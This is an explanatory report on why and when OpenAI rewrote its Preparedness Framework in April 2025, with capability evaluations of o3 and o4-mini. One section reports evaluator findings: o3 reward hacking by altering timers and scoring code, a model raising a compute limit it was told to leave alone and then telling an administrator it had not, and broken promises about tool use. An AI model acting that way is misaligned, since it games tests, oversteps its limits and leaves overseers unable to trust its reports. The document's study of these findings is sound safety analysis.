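# Why OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025: the stated reasons and the timing

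## The framework, its 2023 version and the calendar of April 2025

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what safeguards those models need. OpenAI published the first version, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023. On 15 April 2025 it replaced the beta with a rewritten text, Version 2. OpenAI gave its reasons for the rewrite in the new text. It released one model, GPT-4.1, the day before the rewrite and two more, o3 and o4-mini, the day after.

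Several of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, publish policies of this type. The policies are if-then rules that a company writes before it needs them. The company names the capabilities that could do very serious damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and picks tests that should show how close a model has come to each. It then sets levels of danger and states what must happen at each level before it may release the model or continue training it. Writing the rules early is appealing because a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to judge it safe. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about its legal duties, OpenAI credits METR, an organisation that tests AI models, with first proposing such policies, under the name Responsible Scaling Policies.

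No law required OpenAI to write the Preparedness Framework, and the company did not need a regulator's consent to rewrite it in April 2025. When Version 2 appeared, the technology news site The Decoder noted that AI safety evaluations were still voluntary in the United States and Britain, while the European Union's AI Act would make risk assessments mandatory.

The framework is still in use, although the law has changed since then. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Preparedness Framework's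 highest level of cyber capability.

### How the beta worked

OpenAI wrote the beta about catastrophic risk. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that term covers any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many people. The company tracked four categories of it:

- **Cybersecurity:** using a model to break into computer systems or disrupt them.
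- **CBRN:** using a model to help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
- **Persuasion:** using a model to change what people believe or get them to act on it. Tests for deception also came under this heading.
- **Model autonomy:** a model's ability to act by itself over many steps, including copying itself, gathering resources and doing AI research.

OpenAI added a line for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had identified yet, and gave its staff the job of looking for them.

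Each of the four categories had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Low meant the category was not yet a significant problem. A model rated Low on CBRN, for instance, was about as useful to a would-be attacker as a textbook or a search engine. The table summarizes the definitions of the three upper levels.

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes operators much more productive at key steps of an attack, for example by halving the time | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, or devises and carries out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a high-level goal alone |
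| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the full engineering cycle without human help |
| Persuasion | Persuades about as well as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper | Persuades about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Persuades almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest |
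| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a toy project | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase, a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates in the wild with minimal instruction, or escapes under current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI did not say who would count as a country-wide change agent. It called its estimates of the levels from Medium upwards "speculative" and said it would keep refining them.

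A model received two scores in each category. The pre-mitigation score was meant to reflect the worst case OpenAI knew how to produce. Testers would use prompts tailored to the danger in question and versions of the model with extra training for that misuse, all without safeguards. For the post-mitigation score, they would run the same tests with safeguards in place, which might include training the model to refuse certain requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI committed to testing before, during and after training. One trigger for a new round of tests was a more than twofold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

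The scores fed into three rules:

1. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below.
2. It could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation score was High or below.
3. If a model reached High before mitigation, or if OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to tighten security so that nobody could steal the model and strip out its protections.

Under the release rule, a model that scored High before mitigation could still be released if safeguards brought its post-mitigation score down to Medium. OpenAI noted that releasing a model only to trusted parties might lower the score enough.

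In one of the beta's hypothetical scenarios, OpenAI's Preparedness team, which runs the tests, finds that a newly trained model scores High on persuasion. The team reports this to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results and advises the company's leadership, and the group's chair accepts the evidence. OpenAI must then hold back the release and protect the model against theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups. It releases the model only after staff add safeguards, the score falls to Medium on a retest, and an outside auditor confirms the result.

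The Safety Advisory Group could make recommendations but could not block decisions. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, made the final decisions, and the beta states that leadership could act without the group. The board of directors could reverse a decision.

Changes to the framework itself followed the same process. A team proposing a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it, the Safety Advisory Group assessed the case, and leadership decided. OpenAI called the beta a "living document," so it had planned from the start to revise the framework at some point.

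### System cards, reasoning models and agents

OpenAI published the scores in system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models. Besides catastrophic risk, the cards cover a model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of testers' attempts to make it misbehave, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*.

The o3-mini system card, dated 31 January 2025, shows how OpenAI applied the beta about two and a half months before replacing it (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI rated the model Medium for CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group recommended an overall rating of Medium for the version without mitigations, so o3-mini met the release rule even without its safeguards. It was also the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, because its coding and research engineering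 had improved. A High rating for autonomy would have required real ability at the kind of machine-learning research that leads to self-improvement, and o3-mini still did poorly at that.

o3-mini is a reasoning model, as are o1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI trains these models with large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results over many attempts, so that they work through a problem at length before answering. The written working is known as a chain of thought. GPT-4.1 belongs to OpenAI's other line of models, which answer without that long preliminary stage.

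A model of either line can be more or less "agentic". An agentic system carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* defines agents as systems that "can independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users", and its examples include software engineering and resolving customers' requests. One benchmark in that post, SWE-bench Verified, gives a rough idea of what models could do at the time. A model receives a codebase and a description of a fault, and has to fix the fault. GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks, compared with 33.2% for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the previous November.

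### Version 2 in outline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the beta's four levels with two thresholds, High and Critical, and its four categories with three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI may release it, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Harm counts as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2 also has five Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but that OpenAI does not judge ready for formal thresholds: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards,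 and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework altogether, the change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Two kinds of report support each decision. A Capabilities Report covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the new version, describes it as the old scorecard under a new name. A Safeguards Report covers what protections a model has and how well they work. Version 2 drops the post-mitigation score and the requirement to bring that score down to Medium. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and leadership still decides.

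### The calendar

OpenAI published the two versions 484 days apart, a little under 16 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the beta |
| December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3 |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI issues the o3-mini system card, with scores under the beta |
| Early February 2025 | OpenAI says it will publish a revised framework "later this year" |
| 12 February 2025 | Sam Altman says OpenAI will not release o3 as a separate model |
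| 4 April 2025 | Reuters carries Altman's notice that o3 and o4-mini will come out after all |
| 11 April 2025 | The Financial Times reports on OpenAI's safety testing time |
| 14 April 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes Version 2 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini |

OpenAI disclosed the revision about two months before publishing it. Ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the company wrote that it was "actively working on a revised version" that would refine its risk thresholds and mitigation strategies, but did not say in which month it would publish it. In the same document, it restated the rule against releasing anything above Medium and said that the rule "currently" applied.

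o3 took a less direct route. In December 2024, the month of the preview, OpenAI also invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models. Then the plan changed. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 12 February that the company would build o3 into a larger system, GPT-5. "We will no longer ship o3 as a standalone model," he wrote, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

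Seven weeks later Altman reversed this. Reuters' *BRIEF-OpenAI's Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going To Release O3 And O4-Mini* (2025), dated 4 April, quotes him as saying that both models would come out "after all", probably in a couple of weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"* reports that his reasons included that combining everything into one system had proved harder than OpenAI expected, and that the extra time could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought. OpenAI released the two models 12 days after the Reuters brief.

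The Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) on Friday 11 April, four days before Version 2. By 7 a.m. in New York that day, Chivers (2025) had summarised it for the news site Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*.

The remaining three events fell on consecutive days. On Monday 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. In *GPT-4.1*, published that day, Willison (2025) noted that the models were available only through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own software, and not in ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 came without a system card.

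OpenAI published Version 2 on Tuesday, April 15. It gives o3, which was not yet released, as an example of a frontier model it covers. The next day, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a joint system card, which it described as the first under Version 2. The Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither model reached High in any of the three Tracked Categories.

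## What OpenAI said its reasons were

OpenAI explained the rewrite in three texts, all dated 15 April 2025. Section 1.1 of Version 2 is titled "Why we're updating the Preparedness Framework", and Appendix A is a change log with twelve entries. The third text, the blog post announcing the new version, lists six improvements.

OpenAI gave reasons for revising the framework and for most of the changes, but in none of the three texts did it explain why it published on 15 April instead of in February or June. The reasons for a revision, for each change and for the date may have little to do with each other. For example, a company might decide that it needs new rules because its products are getting more dangerous, drop one old rule because staff never used it, and choose the date because a product launch is coming.

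### The four reasons in section 1.1

OpenAI began section 1.1 by saying that its environment was changing "in four key ways". In each of the next four paragraphs, it made a claim about the world and drew a conclusion about what it had to do.

OpenAI's longest explanation was about stronger models. It wrote that its models had so far been safe to release in the areas it tracked because even the most advanced, tested without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. But it thought that models able to make scientific discoveries were close, that its systems were becoming more agentic, and that they would soon be capable enough to pose a real danger of severe harm. The company could then no longer justify a release by showing that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. It would have to depend on safeguards, and design them before it needed them. OpenAI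 concluded that this would take planning and coordination across the whole company, in addition to measuring what models can do.

OpenAI also wrote that it could develop and release better models "more often than ever", because advances in reasoning unlocked new capabilities with less training than its earlier methods needed. Testing had to keep pace, so OpenAI turned to scalable evaluations, automated tests that stand in for a capability threshold and that staff can rerun for every release. Experts would lead slower, periodic investigations, called deep dives, to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

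OpenAI also said that because more companies were producing frontier models, it was important to share its latest thinking and contribute to common work on safety and security. Its examples were adapting safety work to reasoning models and agentic systems, and arguing for better protection measures as frontier AI spreads. This is an odd reason to give for the rewrite, because OpenAI could have shared its thinking in a research paper without changing any rule in the beta.

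The last of the four reasons is experience. OpenAI and other companies had spent the past year working on safety frameworks and releasing models under them, and OpenAI felt it now had "greater clarity" about which risks to put first and how to approach them. It credited its threat modelling (working out the steps by which a capability could lead to harm), its new tests, outside consultations, published research and its competitors' updated frameworks. In two footnotes, OpenAI wrote that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel the updated policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and that Meta's framework had partly informed the five criteria OpenAI now uses to choose which capabilities to track.

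### The change log and the blog post

OpenAI did not give the same set of reasons in all three texts.

| Reason | Section 1.1 | Change log | Blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models need planned safeguards | Yes, at the head of the list | Yes, in the opening sentence and several entries | Yes, in the opening paragraph |
| Faster releases need scalable evaluations | Yes | Defines scalable evaluations without mentioning release speed | Yes |
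| A crowded field makes it important to share thinking | Yes | No | Only as a promise to share new benchmarks |
| Experience has shown how to do the work better | Yes | Yes, in the opening sentence | Yes |
| The framework should focus on the most severe risks | No | Implied by the entries on criteria and categories | Yes, as the first thing the update does |

The bottom row, on focus, is the important one. OpenAI wrote in the blog post that the update "introduces a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", and put this ahead of stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance for staff. None of the four paragraphs in section 1.1 is about focus. The closest is OpenAI's remark, in the paragraph on experience, about knowing better how to prioritize.

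One stated reason, a sharper focus, describes the new document without explaining why the old focus was too wide. The narrower scope drew much of the criticism that week, but readers have to piece together its justification from parts of Version 2 outside the section that OpenAI labelled as its reasons. In a footnote to its definition of severe harm, OpenAI wrote that it had set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It then listed five criteria, under which a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible to bring about in the same way with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable" (the damage arrives at once or nobody can feasibly undo it). The change log lists the criteria in one entry and the new Tracked Categories in the next, linking the two with the word "accordingly".

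In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), published on the day of the rewrite, the OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the changes were meant to steer the company's work towards safeguards against the most serious dangers. "The purpose of the framework is to focus on catastrophic risks," Agarwal said, adding that the framework was not the whole of safety at OpenAI. The beta version had also focused on catastrophic risks, but the rewrite changed how OpenAI decided which risks counted.

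Altman had made much the same distinction four days earlier, in an interview at the TED conference. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power*, he named bioterrorism, cybersecurity and self-improving models that escape control as the big risks, and separated them from "a lot of other stuff", such as disinformation and models saying things people dislike. These three risks match the three Tracked Categories of Version 2, and disinformation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI was about to remove. OpenAI had probably settled the new scope by then, though Altman's interview remarks were not a formal statement of policy.

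The texts also differ in what OpenAI concluded from competition. In section 1.1, it argued that the growing number of developers made sharing necessary. The blog post and the change log refer to other developers mainly in connection with the marginal-risk clause, which section 1.1 does not mention. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker ones.

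### Which reason explains which change

A reason explains a change if someone who knew only the reason would expect that change more than its opposite. General appeals to experience explain little by this test, because a year of practice could have led OpenAI to keep or drop almost any rule. The table therefore lists experience as an explanation only where OpenAI tied it to something specific, such as an idea it had borrowed or a method it had found inadequate. The right-hand column gives the reason, if any, that OpenAI attached to the change itself.

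| Entry in the change log | Reason in section 1.1 that could explain it | Reason OpenAI gave for the change itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets out how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate | Stronger models | Reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability |
| 2. Defines High and Critical, drops Low and Medium | None clearly | Low and Medium played no operational part |
| 3. Adopts five criteria for what to track | Experience | Partly informed by Meta's framework |
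| 4. Changes the Tracked Categories | None clearly, except for self-improvement | The five criteria |
| 5. Creates Research Categories | Stronger models, increasingly agentic | These areas need more work before formal tracking |
| 6. Describes how to draw out a model's full ability, and defines scalable evaluations and deep dives | Faster releases, for the scalable evaluations | Tests should approximate what a capable attacker could get |
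| 7. Gives safeguard guidelines for each risk | Stronger models | Safeguards should fit the specific risk |
| 8. Establishes Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Stronger models, experience | To support decisions about systems that could pose severe risks |
| 9. Changes how staff judge whether safeguards work | Stronger models, experience | The old method was "flawed" |
| 10. Gives safety drills a lower priority | None clearly | Continuous attack testing is "more durable" |
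| 11. Adds the marginal-risk clause | None clearly | To keep safeguards responsible if a rival's are weaker |
| 12. Clarifies who decides | Stronger models, loosely | None |

Most of OpenAI's stated reasons follow from its models becoming stronger. If OpenAI expected to depend on safeguards soon, it needed rules for choosing them, a report describing them and a better way of checking them. It now considered the beta framework's post-mitigation retests flawed and proposed to assess each safeguard separately. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early online post about the document, supports this part of the explanation, tentatively concluding that OpenAI was thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so fell short of a real commitment.

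Faster releases account for half of one entry in the log, but the press gave this reason more prominence. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report from the day of the rewrite, OpenAI was relying on automated tests "to speed up product development". OpenAI's own explanation was the reverse, that releases had already become more frequent and the tests had to catch up. OpenAI's point about the crowded field in section 1.1 matches no entry in the log.

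The remaining four entries have no clear reason in section 1.1. The only reason given for removing Low and Medium is the one in the log, which is debatable because the beta's release rule depended on a Medium score. OpenAI said what it would do instead of safety drills, which are rehearsals for a fast-moving emergency, but not what any earlier drill had shown. The marginal-risk clause starts from the same fact as the paragraph on the crowded field, but that paragraph concludes that OpenAI should share its thinking, which doesn't justify lowering its safeguards.

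The change in categories is the biggest of the four, and stronger models can explain only part of it. They can explain why self-improvement got its own category, since OpenAI wrote that it posed a separate danger, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track. Nuclear and radiological capabilities became a Research Category for a practical reason unrelated to section 1.1. Most of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI could not fully study the risk on its own. Stronger models would, if anything, be a reason to keep persuasion as a category, because OpenAI's recent models had already risen to Medium there, as Axios noted in its launch-day report. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without specifying which one it failed, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

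The log omits some changes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warned readers not to rely on the log as a record of what had changed, and objected that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns" as an explicit concern. The log has no entry for that change or for the beta's effective-compute trigger for new tests, which has no counterpart in Version 2.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found another omission. Goldman and Kahn quote him as writing that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that if the original model was below High, a fine-tuned version will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly. OpenAI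 may well have made this change to release models faster, since it saves tests, but the company did not say so. Adler was still "overall happy" to see the framework updated and pointed out that nobody had strictly required OpenAI to do it.

Carelessness, or a loose idea of what counts as a "key" change, fits the change log's omissions at least as well as an attempt by OpenAI to hide its retreats. The log also leaves out an improvement, which a company trying to look good would have put near the top. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised Version 2 for its prominent treatment of misalignment during internal deployment, the danger that a model used inside the company acts against its developers' intentions. According to that post, the beta had a single sentence on alignment.

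### No stated reason for the date

The four reasons describe conditions that lasted for months. Releases were already frequent in January, experience had been building up since 2023, and the number of frontier developers did not rise suddenly in the second week of April. OpenAI could have published the same section 1.1 in February or June. Stronger models do imply a deadline, because OpenAI needed the new safeguard rules before its first model reached High. But any date before then would have met that deadline, and even o3 and o4-mini fell short of High.

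Two routine explanations also fail to account for the timing. OpenAI again called the framework a living document in April 2025, but that label sets no date for a revision. Version 2 requires a review at least once a year, but that rule is part of the new document, so it applies only to later revisions.

OpenAI's representatives did not explain the timing in the interviews they gave that week. Agarwal talked to Axios about the framework's purpose and its new research categories, and described the evidence of models concealing what they can do as "very much early glimmers". At TED, Chris Anderson asked Altman about red lines. Altman answered that the Preparedness Framework existed for this and that "we'll update that over time", according to The Singju Post, but he did not mention that the update was four days away. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives no reason for publishing the framework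 just before the launch.

The press coverage did not include an explanation of the date from OpenAI either. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* attributes the change to growing competitive pressure to release models quickly, but that is the reporter's interpretation, and the explanations it quotes from OpenAI come from the blog post. Goldman and Kahn quoted Adler and several outside experts, but no current OpenAI employee. Someone at OpenAI may have explained the date in a social media post that these reports missed. Companies seldom explain why they publish a policy document on a particular day, so the lack of an explanation is not strong evidence of anything.

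OpenAI's reason for rewriting the framework again in 2026 explained the timing, which none of its reasons in April 2025 did. In Version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had just determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI insisted that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

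## The argument that models were about to become dangerous and more agentic

OpenAI's expectation of stronger models explains more of Version 2 than any of its other stated reasons, and it can be checked against later events. The case for building safeguards depends on two premises: that OpenAI's models could not yet cause severe harm, and that more capable, more agentic models soon could.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as enough. OpenAI had already rated several models Medium under the beta framework, which in biology meant that a model could help an expert plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI considered this a limited risk because such experts already know so much. Someone who worries more about a few skilled attackers than about many unskilled ones could reject that judgement. The second premise is a forecast, so it is easier to check.

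### The biology warning of February 2025

OpenAI made the forecast publicly before it rewrote the framework. On 25 February 2025, seven weeks before Version 2, it issued a system card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that ran on an early version of o3 and could search the web over many steps and write a report. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) warns that, according to several biology tests, OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A model that could do this would be rated High, and OpenAI expected its models to reach that level in the near future.

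The date of the warning counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI gave it while the beta framework was still in force, when a High score after mitigation would have blocked a release. If the company had only wanted an excuse to change its framework, it might have announced the danger along with the new rules.

The scores behind the warning were mixed. A research version of the model without the final safety training scored above 20% on questions about each of the five stages of making a biological weapon, and OpenAI noted that the test was close to becoming too easy to be useful. On ProtocolQA, which describes a failed laboratory procedure and asks how to fix it, the best versions scored 27% and 28%, against a median of 42% for 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory work. The model could pull together a lot of dangerous information, but it was well behind working scientists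 at fixing failed experiments, which is probably the help a novice would need most.

Deep research was also the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had rated o3-mini Low. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Deep research solved 47% of the professional-level challenges without web access and 70% with it. Both scores were below OpenAI's threshold for High. The 70% was inflated because the model had found hints or answers online in some attempts. When OpenAI excluded those attempts, web access made no significant difference.

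OpenAI cautioned against reading too much into these challenges. Each is a single, well-defined task, and the solver knows there is a flaw to find. Real attackers have to chain several flaws together, avoid detection and work out which weaknesses matter. OpenAI gave no warning about cybersecurity comparable to the one about biology, so the published evidence for its forecast was mostly about biology when it wrote Version 2.

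### What o3 and o4-mini could do

OpenAI (2025) repeated the February warning almost word for word in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, dated the day after Version 2. The biology results were somewhat stronger this time. OpenAI tested the models it was about to release and "helpful-only" versions, which it had trained to answer every request, even unsafe ones.

- **Questions on the five stages of making a weapon:** The helpful-only versions again scored above 20% on every stage. The release versions refused all the questions about operational planning.
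- **Virology troubleshooting:** Both models beat the average human score of 40% on 350 multiple-choice questions. So did the older GPT-4o, so this result is weak evidence that a new danger was close.
- **ProtocolQA:** The helpful-only o3 with web access was the only version that did not fall below the experts' median of 42%. None reached 54%, which OpenAI calls the expert consensus score.
- **Tacit knowledge:** These questions cover things that people normally learn only by working in the field. Both models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but not the consensus score of 80%.

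The next table gives results for hacking, AI research and long tasks. A model passes a hacking challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This fairly measures what a patient attacker could achieve but overstates the model's reliability.

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 89% | 80% | 82% (deep research, no web) |
| Hacking challenges, college level | 68% | 55% | 55% (deep research, no web) |
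| Hacking challenges, professional level | 59% | 41% | 47% (deep research, no web) |
| Reproducing code changes by OpenAI's staff | 44% | 39% | – |
| Replicating AI research papers from scratch | 18% | 24% | 23% (o1) |
| Length of task completed half the time (METR) | about 90 minutes | about 75 minutes | 54 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

OpenAI had also built the more realistic hacking test that it promised in February, a "cyber range" with two scenarios. The harder one imitates the network of a small online shop. The attacker starts with control of one machine and has to find an administrator's password, get into the web server, run code there and steal data from cloud storage. The easier one involves two machines, a password left in a plain file and a flawed system service. Neither model solved either scenario unaided or with a rough plan of the attack. In the easier scenario, o4-mini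 reached the last flaw by itself but failed to exploit it properly. Both models solved the scenarios fairly reliably when given part of the solution as code.

Pattern Labs, an outside security company now called Irregular, reached a similar result with its own challenges. o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy challenges and 7 of the 13 medium ones, while o4-mini solved 14 easy and 9 medium. Neither solved any of the four hard ones. The company observed that the models sometimes found information they needed to get further into a system and then ignored it. It concluded that neither model posed a significant risk as a tool for attacks.

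In AI research, the models were good at short, well-specified tasks. They got nearly perfect scores on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, and the helpful-only o3 fixed 71% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. But o3 did worse than the older o1 at replicating research papers, which is closer to a researcher's work, and o4-mini beat o1 by only one percentage point.

### Longer tasks, and cheating on them

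The best evidence that models were becoming more agentic came from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. According to OpenAI, METR found that o3 and o4-mini were ahead of all other public models and above METR's projection from earlier trends. In the online discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter compared o3's time horizon of an hour and a half with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then less than two months old. A METR employee confirmed that Claude had run on the same tasks.

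The same commenter guessed that the fast progress applied mainly to well-defined tasks that a computer can score, and that performance on realistic tasks would improve at the slower, long-term rate. If so, o3's 90-minute horizon made it look closer to running a real attack or research project than it was. The cyber range results fit this view.

METR also caught o3 reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. In one test, o3 had to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. It successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by altering the timer so that its program seemed to finish almost at once.

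METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published that June, reports that an earlier version of o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs across METR's general software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. METR thinks the model may have cheated more on research tasks because it could see all the scoring code. After one attempt to cheat, METR asked o3 whether its plan was in line with what the user wanted, and o3 answered no ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

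METR considered this behaviour relatively benign because o3 openly described what it was doing and its tricks were easy to spot. The findings still support OpenAI's forecast in one respect, since a model that knowingly ignores what its user wants is a bigger problem when it works unsupervised with access to other systems than when it writes a short program. They also raise doubts about testing, because a model that will manipulate one test to score higher might manipulate another to score lower. METR saw no sign that o3 was hiding its abilities, but could not rule this out from the model's output alone.

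Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave o3 and o4-mini a goal and observed their behaviour. In one test, a model had 100 units of computing credit, too few for its task, and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 and then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for extra access rights, and then used it. But both models scored lower than o1 on Apollo's tests for scheming, so deception did not simply rise with ability. When Apollo told the models to sabotage another AI system, o3 scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for o3-mini. This measures o3's ability to sabotage when instructed, not its inclination to do so, and Apollo ran some of these tests only once.

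The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* covered the work of METR and Apollo. Both were less alarmed than the headline suggests. METR did not think its results pointed to a significant risk of catastrophe, and Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

### Why OpenAI rated both models below High

Version 2 sets demanding thresholds for High capability. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives someone with only basic technical training enough help to create a known threat, measured against what that person could have done with 2021 tools. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In AI self-improvement, it has to be as useful as giving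 every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

The verdict on cybersecurity looks sound. A model that needs part of the solution to get through a small shop's network is not able to automate attacks on defended targets, and an outside company agreed. The verdict on self-improvement is also easy to defend, because both models did badly on open-ended research.

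The decision on biology was closer. OpenAI held that o3 could help experts but could not yet help novices enough. However, all four biology tests in the system card consist of questions, and OpenAI reported no trial there in which novices tried laboratory work with the model's help. It had to infer what a novice could do from how well the model answered. Version 2 allows this sort of inference. Test scores inform the decision, but the Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

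The findings on cheating and deception had little effect on the rating. In Version 2, sandbagging and undermining safeguards are Research Categories, which have no High threshold. Testers who find evidence of sandbagging are supposed to use a better method or assume the model is more capable than it appears. Evidence that a model undermines safeguards changes OpenAI's obligations only if the model has already reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category.

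Both models were below High, so the new rules on safeguards did not bind OpenAI at the first launch they covered, and it did not have to write a Safeguards Report for either model. This is consistent with the argument, which was about preparing for later models. OpenAI still added protections, including training the models to refuse dangerous biological requests and monitoring how people used them.

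### What happened after the forecast

| Date | Model | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium in all four categories of the beta |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High in all three Tracked Categories |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity |
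| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |

The forecast first came true in biology. In July 2025, three months after Version 2, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer to carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

The biological evidence was still inconclusive more than a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, again presented the High rating for biology as a precaution that further laboratory studies might overturn. Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thought that two of the tests might have become too easy. On ProtocolQA, Astra scored 41%, or 45% if refusals counted as correct, against a warning level of 54%. The helpful-only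 o3 with web access had already scored 42% in April 2025. The two models' scores are not perfectly comparable, but they are close, and OpenAI rated o3 below High and Astra High. The biology ratings may therefore show OpenAI becoming more cautious as much as its models becoming more dangerous.

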